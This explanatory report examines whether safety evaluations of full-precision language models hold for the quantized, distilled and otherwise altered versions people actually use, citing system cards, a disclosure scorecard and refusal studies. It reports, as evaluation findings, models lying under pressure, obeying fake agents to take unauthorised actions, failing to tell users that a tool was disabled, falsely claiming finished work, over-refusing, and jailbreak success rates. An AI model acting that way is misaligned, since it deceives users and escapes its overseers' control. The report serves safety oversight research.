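# Whether safety evaluations of full models hold for the quantized and distilled versions people use

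## What are quantized and distilled versions, and what does a safety evaluation measure?

A large language model is a program that writes text by doing arithmetic with billions of stored numbers, called weights. Before releasing a model, its developer usually tests it for safety, for instance by counting how often it declines to help with a crime, and reports the results in a system card or model card. Those tests are run on one set of weights at one numerical precision. Many people use a slightly different version because the full set of weights is large and expensive to run.

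Suppose a developer tests a chat model that stores each weight in 16 bits and reports that it declined 95 of 100 harmful requests. A volunteer downloads the weights, rounds each one to fit into about 4 bits, and puts the smaller file online, where somebody downloads it to an ordinary laptop. The developer's result describes the 16-bit model, and perhaps nobody has counted refusals for the 4-bit copy. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes this as the usual situation on laptops and phones. Often a third party makes the 4-bit copy with a single command. People check that it is still about as capable as the original, but assume that it refuses the same requests.

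The evaluated version is the model that the developer tested, with its precision and settings. The served version is the model and surrounding software that answer the user. When the two differ, it is often because someone has derived a smaller or cheaper variant from the evaluated model, either by quantization, which rounds the model's numbers, or by distillation, which trains another model to imitate it. The question is whether the 95 still holds for the variant.

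### How rounding works

Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so a 4-bit copy has to move each weight to the nearest value on a short list. In its simplest form the rule is

w' = s × round(w/s)

Here w is the original weight, s is the step between neighbouring values on the list, and w' is the value that the copy uses. The software divides the weight by the step, rounds the result to a whole number, and multiplies that number by the step. It needs to store only the whole number and the step.

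For example, the weights 0.70, −0.30, 0.12 and 0.04 can be quantized with a step of 0.1. Dividing them by the step gives 7, −3, 1.2 and 0.4. Rounding gives 7, −3, 1 and 0, and multiplying by the step again gives 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. The first two weights are unchanged, 0.12 loses a sixth of its value, and 0.04 becomes 0. A step of 0.1 keeps the arithmetic easy, but it is also close to what real software would pick, because four bits commonly hold the whole numbers from −8 to 7, and this step puts the largest weight exactly at 7.

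One large weight can make the rounding of nearby weights less accurate. If the 0.70 were 7.0, the step would have to be 1.0, and the other three weights would all become 0. Quantization software therefore splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own step, which takes up some extra space. In the default 4-bit format that Kaya tested, each group of 64 weights shares 32 bits of scaling information, so the format uses 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, it would use 5 bits.

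A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. At 4.5 bits per weight it takes up about 39 GB, which fits on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. The smaller copy is usually faster too, because the machine has to read through the weights again for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The table shows both effects for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. The figures come from llama.cpp's *quantize*, the manual page for the rounding tool in llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers.

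| Type of file | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (16-bit) | 16.00 | 14.96 | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 51 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 72 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 | 80 |
| IQ1_S | 2.00 | 1.87 | 80 |

The names describe the files only roughly. IQ1_S uses 2 bits per weight despite the 1 in its name, and Q4_K_M uses 4.89 bits in this model but 5.00 in the smaller models that Kaya used. Two files that people both call "4-bit" can differ in how many bits they use, how they group the weights and how they choose the rounded values. It therefore helps to speak of a build, meaning one particular quantized file or deployment made with a given method, bit width and settings.

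### GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ

Anyone looking for a quantized model to download will see these three names, which do not all refer to the same kind of thing.

GGUF is a file format that packs a model's weights together with the other data needed to run it. The llama.cpp project introduced it in August 2023, according to The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in a British register of file formats. The format supports many quantized types, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *GGUF*, so it does not prescribe one way of rounding. All the types in the table above come as GGUF files.

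*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that rounds a layer's weights in sequence. After each step, the method adjusts the weights not yet rounded to cancel the error just introduced. The error is measured by running a small sample of text through the layer and comparing its output before and after rounding. Quantizing a model with about 175 billion weights took about four GPU hours.

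AWQ is also a rounding method, based on the fact that errors in some weights matter more than errors in others. A layer multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds up the results. If the four weights from the example receive the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 10, the original layer outputs 0.70 − 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.92, and the rounded one outputs 0.5. Nearly all of the error comes from the smallest weight, because it is multiplied by the largest input.

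Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in a real model in *AWQ*. When they rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older model, to 3 bits, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 10.86 to 23.54. When they left just 1% of the weights unrounded, choosing those with the largest inputs, perplexity was only 11.39. Choosing the 1% by the size of the weights themselves barely helped. Mixing precisions is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets a similar effect by multiplying an important weight by some factor before rounding and dividing its input by the same factor. In the example, doubling the weight of 0.04 gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1, and halving the input gives 5. Their product is 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the layer outputs 1.0, much closer to the correct 0.92 than before.

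Both methods are designed to keep the layers' outputs close to the original model's on sample text. Neither includes a direct test of whether the finished model still declines harmful requests.

### Weights, activations and the KV cache

The rounding described so far applies only to weights. A running model also produces temporary numbers, called activations, as the input passes through its layers, and software can round those too. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 when both use 8 bits. Activations are harder to round than weights because they change with every input and a few of them can be very large. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* that a few such outliers stretch the range and squeeze most of the other values into too few steps. The 7.0 among small weights caused the same problem,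 but with activations nobody can fix the step once and for all in advance.

Software can also quantize the KV cache, where a model stores intermediate results (called keys and values) for earlier tokens so that it does not have to compute them again. This cache takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation. *Kitty* (2025) points out that weight quantization happens once, after training, whereas the software has to quantize the cache continuously as the model runs. Quantizing the cache leaves the weights unchanged, and *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) defines the technique this way. Two companies can therefore run the same weight file and still serve different versions if only one of them quantizes the cache. Because the model keeps reusing the cached values, Song and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate as the reply goes on. Such errors have little time to build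 up in a test made of short questions and answers.

### Rounding after training, and training for low precision

All the methods above take a finished model and round its numbers, which is called post-training quantization. The alternative is quantization-aware training, in which the developer trains the model with rounded numbers so that it adapts to them.

The training software usually keeps a precise master copy of each weight. It uses the rounded value to produce an output, then corrects the master copy based on the errors in that output. Suppose the master weight is 0.04, weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, and each correction adds 0.001. If the software stored only the rounded weight, the weight would start at 0 and round back to 0 after every correction. With a master copy, the corrections add up, and after twelve of them the weight is 0.052, which rounds to 0.1. A tiny change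 in a weight normally leaves its rounded value unchanged, so calculus doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight. The usual fix, called the straight-through estimator, is to compute the corrections as if the rounding were not there.

In 2023 Lin and colleagues wrote that such training could not easily scale up to large language models, but companies have since used it on them. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company ran the later stages of training with more than 90% of the weights in a format called MXFP4, at 4.25 bits per weight. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did something similar on a much larger scale with *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The model card describes Kimi K3 as natively MXFP4, with quantization-aware training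 from the fine-tuning stage onward.

The distinction between a 16-bit original and a 4-bit copy doesn't apply to these models. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files, one user asked when the 16-bit version would come out, and others replied that there was none. More precise master copies probably existed during training, but the developer trained the model to work with the rounded values, and nobody serves the model from the master copies. The low-precision release is therefore the original, and safety evaluations ought to test that version.

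*Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares its compressed models with the developer's release, which is 16-bit for Alibaba's Qwen models and native 4-bit for Kimi-K2.5, a predecessor of K3. This report follows the same convention and uses "full precision" to mean the format in which the developer released or tested the weights before anyone compressed them, usually 16 bits but sometimes 4. A native 4-bit model can still have variants, since other people can convert it to another format or compress it further. According to llama.cpp's manual, rounding weights a second time can severely reduce quality compared with starting from 16 or 32 bits.

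### Distillation

Distillation is another way to produce a model that is cheaper to run. A developer collects answers to many prompts from a large model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar answers. (Some methods also use the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token.) The student is usually much smaller. A student with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, less than half of what a teacher with 70 billion weights needs even after 4-bit rounding. The student can be quantized too, which reduces it to about 4.5 GB.

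Quantization and distillation both produce smaller models, but the results are very different. Quantization alters a model that already exists. Every weight in the copy corresponds to a weight in the original and, with plain rounding, normally lies within half a quantization step of it. This is a reason to expect the two models to behave alike, but it doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, since billions of small errors can add up or cancel out. Anyone who has both files can measure how far apart they are.

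Distillation trains a different model, the student, to match the teacher's behaviour on a set of prompts chosen by the developer. The student's weights do not correspond to the teacher's, and it may have a different number of them. If the prompts were all mathematics problems, the training data contains no examples of the teacher refusing a request for a weapon. The student's safety behaviour may then depend more on the model it started from than on the teacher. A safety result for the teacher is therefore much weaker evidence about the student than a result for a 16-bit model is about its 4-bit copy.

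### What a safety evaluation measures

"The model passed its safety evaluation" can mean at least three things, and a variant can differ from the original in only one of them.

Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do harmful things. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, for skills in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. Refusals interfere with these tests because they hide the ability that the tester wants to measure. OpenAI therefore also trained versions of the model for biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that even these did not reach the level that its own policy calls "High".

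Other evaluations measure propensities, meaning what a model tends to do in response to ordinary or hostile requests. For example, they test whether it refuses to help with a crime, makes up facts or favours one group of people over another. They may also test whether a model working as an agent with access to someone's files deletes something to cover up a mistake. OpenAI's model card has separate sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model out of refusing), made-up facts and bias.

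The best-known number of this kind is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model declines. A judge, often another language model, labels each reply, and judges disagree. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested quantized models for refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks, then had a second model relabel 11,470 of the replies. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them. That is decent agreement, but a refusal rate still depends on the judge and the list of requests as well as on the model. It can also mislead on its own, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. Kaya therefore also sent the models harmless requests, some of which looked like jailbreaks, to see how often they refused those.

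Other evaluations test the whole system. A company that runs a chatbot usually surrounds the model with other software, such as filters that screen the user's messages and the model's replies, or monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. Testers attack the complete service to see whether any harmful output reaches the user. A good result may be due mostly to the filters rather than the model. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card instead of a system card because other people would build the systems around these models, and some of them would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products.

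After quantizing a model, people normally run ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. A good score shows that the copy is still useful, but these benchmarks do not measure safety. Kadadekar included two of them in the study but did not count them as safety measures.

### Three routes from the developer to the user

How much of an evaluation applies to a given user depends partly on how the model reaches them.

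The most direct way to use a model is through the developer's own service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or the programming interface through which Moonshot AI sells access to Kimi K3. The developer controls the weights, the precision, the cache and the filters, and could in principle test exactly what it serves. Users see only the replies and have no direct way to tell whether the precision has changed.

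People can also use an open-weight model through a host, a company that runs other developers' models on its own machines and sells access to them. The host picks the build and decides whether to round the cache and whether to install its own filters. The model keeps the developer's name, and customers may well assume that the developer's test results still apply to it.

The last route is a local copy on the user's computer or phone. The user can at least see which file they have, and a name like Q4_K_M partly describes how it was made. But the file often comes from a stranger, and the developer's filters run on the developer's servers, not on the user's device. Unless the user installs a replacement, the only safeguard left is the model's tendency to refuse, which now depends on rounded weights.

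## Which versions do developers serve, and which do they test?

Developers release some models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3, in low precision. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic and published the weights in an 8-bit format in December 2024. If the developer tested the released file, the results apply directly to anyone who runs it.

A host can convert a model's weights to a different format from the one the developer released. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what developers and hosts disclose about the models they serve. They found that the host Together AI lists a precision for each model and serves gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, the format OpenAI released it in. Groq, another host, serves the same model without disclosing the precision, so customers cannot tell which format it uses. Groq may well use MXFP4 too. It could also have unpacked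 the weights into 16 bits, which loses nothing because every 4-bit value has an exact 16-bit equivalent, or converted them to another short format, which rounds them a second time.

The serving precision of closed models, whose weights only the developer and its partners hold, is not public. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI describe the models they tested without giving a precision or naming the processors. Abraham and Bucknall also found no disclosure of quantization at Azure OpenAI, AWS Bedrock or Google Vertex AI, the cloud services where businesses buy GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Nobody outside the companies can therefore work out what share of chatbot replies comes from quantized models. At least one large closed service probably serves models at 8 or 4 bits because it costs much less, but that is only a guess from incentives.

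### Smaller models with the same family name

Developers say more about their smaller models, and some openly call them distilled. DeepSeek published six small models distilled from its R1 model in January 2025, and Google announced in 2024 that it had trained Gemini 1.5 Flash by distillation from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI is vaguer about GPT-6, which comes in three versions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers Astra, the most capable version, and its appendix covers Sol, a cheaper alternative, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI writes that Sol and Luna use "the same types of data and training" as Astra, which leaves open whether they were distilled.

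Users can also get a smaller model without choosing it, as they could in ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the service combined a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and a router, a program that decided which of the two answered each message. Once a user reached a usage limit, mini versions of both models answered instead, so a person using "GPT-5" could have received answers from four different models.

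Which model answers matters for safety. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and counted how often each model avoided an unsafe reply. On requests about illicit activity and non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking succeeded 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main, the fast model, 93.4%. The fast model therefore failed about thirteen times as often (6.6% against 0.5%), and the router determined which model answered each message. OpenAI also tested the mini models and reported their results for disallowed content, jailbreaks and images in an appendix. Its table on deception, which covers behavior such as claiming to have finished an impossible coding task, includes only gpt-5-thinking and the older o3.

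For GPT-6, OpenAI published results for all three versions side by side. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks in a fixed set that each version resisted. Attacker models had written these jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI tested the three versions without the filters that protect its products.

| Topic of the attack | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
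| Biology, severe | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyberattacks | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

In the severe biology category, Luna gave in to 27% of the attacks and Astra to 1.8%, a fifteenfold difference within one product family. The order varies, since Luna resisted more cyberattack prompts than Sol did. OpenAI suggests that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate. The gap almost disappears in a separate test of biology refusals, where Astra and Sol gave safe answers to 99.8% of the severe prompts and Luna to 98.5%. A reader who saw only the second test could easily conclude that the three versions were interchangeable.

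A small model's weaker defences may matter less because the model is less able to help with dangerous tasks. The GPT-6 results partly support this argument. When OpenAI asked the models to write working attacks on recently disclosed software flaws, Astra succeeded in up to 31.5% of cases, Sol in up to 5.5% and Luna in none. But smaller models are not always less capable. In 2025 OpenAI tested whether GPT-5 models could break into simulated computer networks. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five scenarios, while the mini version solved one, in two of its 30 attempts. With hints, the mini version was the first OpenAI model to break into a simulated online shop. According to OpenAI, the mini version probably did better because the larger model typically spent less time on its solutions. Neither result came close to OpenAI's threshold for serious risk, but testing only the larger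 model would have led evaluators to underestimate the smaller one.

Some differences between models don't follow size. OpenAI planted a message board where apparent fellow agents asked the GPT-6 models to do things they had no permission to do. Sol carried out an unauthorised action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra and Luna never did. Testing Astra would not have revealed Sol's behaviour, whether or not OpenAI distilled Sol from Astra.

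### What system cards call the tested model

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Evaluations take weeks and training often continues in the meantime, so the tested checkpoint may be older than the one the developer releases.

OpenAI's December 2024 release of o1 is the best-known case. In the system card, o1 did worse than its own preview version on several tests. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, suspected that OpenAI had "over-quantized" the model or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well than the released o1. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a blog post by thezvi, describes the exchange. Thezvi asked OpenAI which results applied to the final model and had received no substantive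 answer two days later.

thezvi objected most strongly to the use of an older checkpoint for the tests of dangerous capabilities. Those tests are supposed to show that a model is safe to release, and a weaker checkpoint can make it look less dangerous than it is. Roon's answer was that these tests certify that a model is not dangerous and do not try to show off its abilities. That defence works only if the released model was not much more capable than the tested one, and Roon had also written that the released version should be better than the checkpoint behind some of the benchmark scores. The evidence for the mismatch is an employee's posts, and they don't establish exactly which results it affected. Still, Patel's guess about quantization shows how little outsiders had to go on. Rounding, a shorter thinking time and an older checkpoint can all lower a score, and the card did not give enough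 detail to tell them apart.

Later cards are often more explicit about which version was tested. In the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI says it ran all evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". The tested weights were therefore not quite the released ones, and xAI doesn't explain what changed in between. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives dates for some outside tests. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, worked with a version of gpt-5-thinking from July 13 and a version without safety training from July 26, before the release on August 7.

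Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has the most precise wording of the four cards compared below, but it still needs careful reading. Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Near the beginning, Anthropic writes that the evaluations come from the final snapshots "unless otherwise specified". In the risk assessment summary, it states that all the evaluations in that section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that the chemical and biological tests used several snapshots, and that several of the reported scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests.

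A version without safety training is useful because refusals would otherwise hide what the model knows. The one Anthropic tested also comes from an earlier point in training than the released model, but Anthropic calls it representative. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. The lower score is only 0.01 above that threshold, so a slightly different snapshot could fall below it. That would have made little difference here, because Anthropic had already decided to treat the model as able to help with known biological weapons and to protect it accordingly.

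The table compares what the developers disclose where they describe the tested model.

| Card | Tested version | Precision or hardware | Smaller or cheaper versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (August 2025) | Names such as gpt-5-thinking; dated July versions for SecureBio | Not given | Mini and nano models tested in an appendix |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | Near-final release checkpoint | Not given | Itself a cheaper alternative to Grok 4; tested with and without reasoning |
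| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Final snapshots, with an earlier helpful-only version for some biology scores | Not given | Two configurations of the same weights |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 (September 2026) | Names such as GPT-6 Astra | Not given | Sol and Luna tested in an appendix |

Google's practice is similar to OpenAI's. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro identifies the tested model only by its product line name, and Meta does the same. They found that DeepSeek, the only Chinese developer they examined, published no numerical safety results and no safety comparisons between versions.

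### Why "final snapshot" leaves the precision open

"Final snapshot" refers to the point in training that a model's weights come from. Before a company can sell access to the model, its engineers load those weights into software that answers many users at once. They also choose the processors, and they may round the weights, activations or KV cache to 8 or 4 bits. The model still comes from the final snapshot after these steps.

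A company could test the final snapshot at 16 bits on its research computers, sell an 8-bit copy, and truthfully write that it tested the final snapshot and that customers receive it. Another company could use identical wording after running its tests through the same service that customers use, and its results would cover the rounding in use that day. One more sentence in the card would distinguish the two cases, such as a statement that the tests ran on the production service with 8-bit weights and a 16-bit cache.

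The phrase leaves out several things besides precision, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. xAI tested Grok 4 Fast on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie, and the model lied in 47% of cases. When xAI added a few sentences telling it to be truthful, the rate fell to 21%. The deployed system prompt did not contain those sentences, so 47% is the better guide to the product as xAI sold it. With reasoning switched off, the same checkpoint lied 63% of the time without the extra instructions and 54% with them.

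The testing software also affects scores. In 2026 Anthropic updated the program that runs one of its virology tests to handle the newer models' thinking and effort settings. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for the risk. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test about three weeks after publication because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. A variant's score can thus differ from the published one for reasons unrelated to rounding. Anyone who compares a quantized copy with a number in a system card, without rerunning the original under the same conditions, will mix these effects with those of rounding.

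### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Individual cards don't show how common these gaps are. Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure this with a scorecard for seven hosts and nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21). They focused on silent updates, which are changes to a deployed system that affect users without public notice. Quantization, a new filter or a new system prompt counts as a silent update if the company doesn't disclose it.

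The scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether customers can keep using one fixed version of a model, whether the developer announces changes, and whether a published safety test identifies the version on sale. Another four questions apply only to hosts. One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to each company's API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals. The scores are more reliable on questions where every company got zero, because the researchers searched for counterexamples in those cases.

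The developers earned an average of 16.4 out of 37 possible points. OpenAI earned the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The results for individual questions are more informative than the totals.

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
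| A documented way to stay on one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of which fixed version each general name currently means | 2 |
| The exact tested version, under a name that customers can request | 1 |
| A way to link a reply from the API to a particular safety evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but outsiders have no way to connect those results to the model they are using. The GPT-5 card, for example, reports scores for gpt-5-thinking, while API customers request gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall found no statement from OpenAI that the two are the same, though the date in the API name is the day OpenAI published the card, which suggests they are.

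Anthropic is the one developer that names the version it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it tested the final released snapshot. Customers can request that snapshot by a name that always refers to it. But some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Those figures don't describe the model on sale, although they are a cautious estimate of the worst case.

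A model name can refer to different models over time, even when the company documents the changes. DeepSeek's API has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, and over nineteen months, ten documented releases changed the model behind that name. Two researchers who tested "deepseek-chat" a year apart probably tested different models, and a safety result for the first would be weak evidence about the second. Chatbot versions are even harder to identify. Seven of the nine developers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated version its chatbot uses.

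Among the hosts, only Together AI discloses the precision of each model. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the other six could do so too and have chosen not to. That seems right for a host that prepares its own builds, since it must know the format of the files it loads, but a cloud service that sells a closed model might need the developer's permission to publish such details. Replicate, another host, labels each deployed version with a content hash, a short code computed from the files, which may be more useful than a stated precision. Changing a single weight would change the code, so a tester can record the code and check later whether the service still offers the same version. The tester still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the code identifies.

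Outsiders could make up for poor documentation by testing the services themselves, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere explicitly forbids benchmarking. The other five prohibit using the service to build competing products, in wording that might also cover tests.

### How often do developers test what they serve?

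Whether developers test the versions they serve depends on how the versions differ. Developers often test their smaller models. OpenAI did so for both GPT-5 and GPT-6, and six of the nine developers in the scorecard publish safety comparisons between models they sell side by side. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity, so the stricter category also covers the two cheaper ones. OpenAI also seems to document at least some later changes, since its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026.

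OpenAI has also retested a model whose weights had not changed. In September 2026 it launched dots, agents that work for long periods on a user's behalf and run on GPT-6 Astra. It repeated many of Astra's alignment tests with the new software around the model. It also sent the agents 50,000 simulated emails, of which 16,600 were attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. Most results were close to those for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the same model. In one test, OpenAI disabled the search tool, and the model failed to mention this to the user 1.6% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and between 2.5% and 3.3% of the time with the time limits designed for dots.

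In other cases developers have said that they did not run a test. GPT-5 had a "pro" setting that used the same model with more computation for each answer. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for this setting because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies". It did test the pro setting separately on biology, where the model was close to a risk threshold and extra computation might have pushed it over. With GPT-6, OpenAI left Luna out of the tests of whether a model can control its written reasoning. It also skipped the hardest biology tests for Luna, which had scored below an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the easier ones.

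Anthropic made a similar inference when it measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and concluded that Claude Fable 5 would do so at a similar rate, "given that they are the same underlying model". This is reasonable when two products share their weights and differ mainly in their filters, but it is weaker for a quantized copy, whose weights differ slightly from the original's.

Outsiders can't even tell whether the tested and served models differ in precision. None of the four cards in the earlier table gives the precision in its description of the tested model, and the companies don't publish the precision they serve. They may all test exactly what they sell, or some may test at 16 bits and serve at 8. Abraham and Bucknall likewise caution that a low score on their scorecard is not evidence of misconduct.

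Even less is known about hosts. The scorecard's questions for them cover versions, formats and records, but not whether they ran any safety tests on their own builds. A host that converts an open-weight model to 4 bits may have rerun all of the developer's evaluations or none.

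## Does lower precision change whether a model refuses?

Researchers send the same harmful requests to a model before and after quantization and compare the refusal rates. They keep the judge and settings the same so that only the rounding differs. If the original refuses 95 of 100 requests and the 4-bit copy refuses 85, the shift is −10 percentage points.

Researchers have compared well over a hundred quantized builds in this way, and their results disagree. Some find that refusals drop sharply at 4 bits, and others find almost no change. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a paper on how well models recognise danger at different precisions, cites a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues as showing that compression can weaken or strengthen refusal. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the models, the quantization methods and the ways of counting a refusal.

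### Refusals can fall while quality scores hold

Kadadekar tested whether good quality scores after quantization justify skipping safety tests. The study used six open models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights: Mistral 7B, Phi-2, two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. It covered 51 combinations of model and format. Six were baselines, at 16 bits where possible. The other 45 were quantized, 34 as GGUF files from Q8_0 down to Q2_K and 11 as AWQ or GPTQ builds at 4 bits.

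Each build answered about 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. One quality score, BERTScore, measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Kadadekar called a build a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met that definition.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
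|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ builds, and the study tested only 11 of those. The six Q4_K_M files did much better at a similar number of bits. None of their refusal rates changed by more than 2.7 points, as measured by the judge model, though one file failed Kadadekar's wider set of safety checks. Kaya also found no shift in refusal in the Q4_K_M builds of two small models.

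Quality tests can miss a loss of refusals because they consist of harmless tasks, such as summarising an article or writing code, which a model can do well without ever refusing anything. Rounding a model's weights might leave its summaries just as good and still make it answer a request for a phishing email.

A quality score could still serve as a warning sign if it reliably fell when refusals did. Kadadekar checked 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, and in every one the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. BERTScore correlated positively with refusal in three models and negatively in the other three. A company that set an acceptable quality loss using the first three could be misled when it applied that limit to the others. Each correlation uses only a handful of builds, so some of the signs are probably due to chance, but a reliable indicator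 would have been more consistent.

The wording of the refusals was more informative. Builds that refused less also tended to lose their usual opening phrases and start their refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar combined several such changes into an index, which flagged all nine hidden-danger builds and one borderline build, and rated 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low-risk. Kadadekar chose the cutoff to fit these same builds, so the index may do worse on new ones. Computing it still requires sending harmful requests to the model, so it saves less work than it seems to.

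The biggest numbers in the table need to be read with some caution. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, a self-published report on the same experiments, attributes the higher quality scores of the 4-bit Llama 1B builds to degenerate, repetitive output. Anyone who read a few of these builds' answers would probably have noticed that something was wrong. The Llama 3B and Mistral builds are more worrying because their quality scores barely changed.

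Kadadekar also counted refusals in two ways, by matching stock phrases and by using a judge model. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B, the two counts differed by 65 points. The falls in the table appear to be based on phrase matching. On the judge model's count, the largest change for any AWQ or GPTQ build was 57 points instead of 68. No Q3_K_S build changed by more than about 8 points, so the Llama 1B file would no longer be on the list. But at least one AWQ build and one GPTQ build still changed by more than 50 points, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on phrase matching.

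In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) found the same mismatch between quality and refusal on medical prompts. They tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights at 16 bits and after GPTQ rounding to 8 and 4 bits. They gave each model 450 harmful medical requests and counted refusals with a keyword program they had checked by hand. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5 7B lost less than 2% of its accuracy on each of three multiple-choice medical tests, but its refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, or about 30 fewer refusals.

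Twagirayezu and Mitra report this as a fall of 17.8%, because they divide the change by the original rate. This can make a small change look large when the original rate is low. Meditron 7B, a medical model, lost 28.3% of its refusals by this measure, but its refusal rate only fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, and it was already answering about nine in ten harmful requests before quantization. Refusal rates at 16 bits ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the five models, so the choice of model affected refusals far more than the choice of precision.

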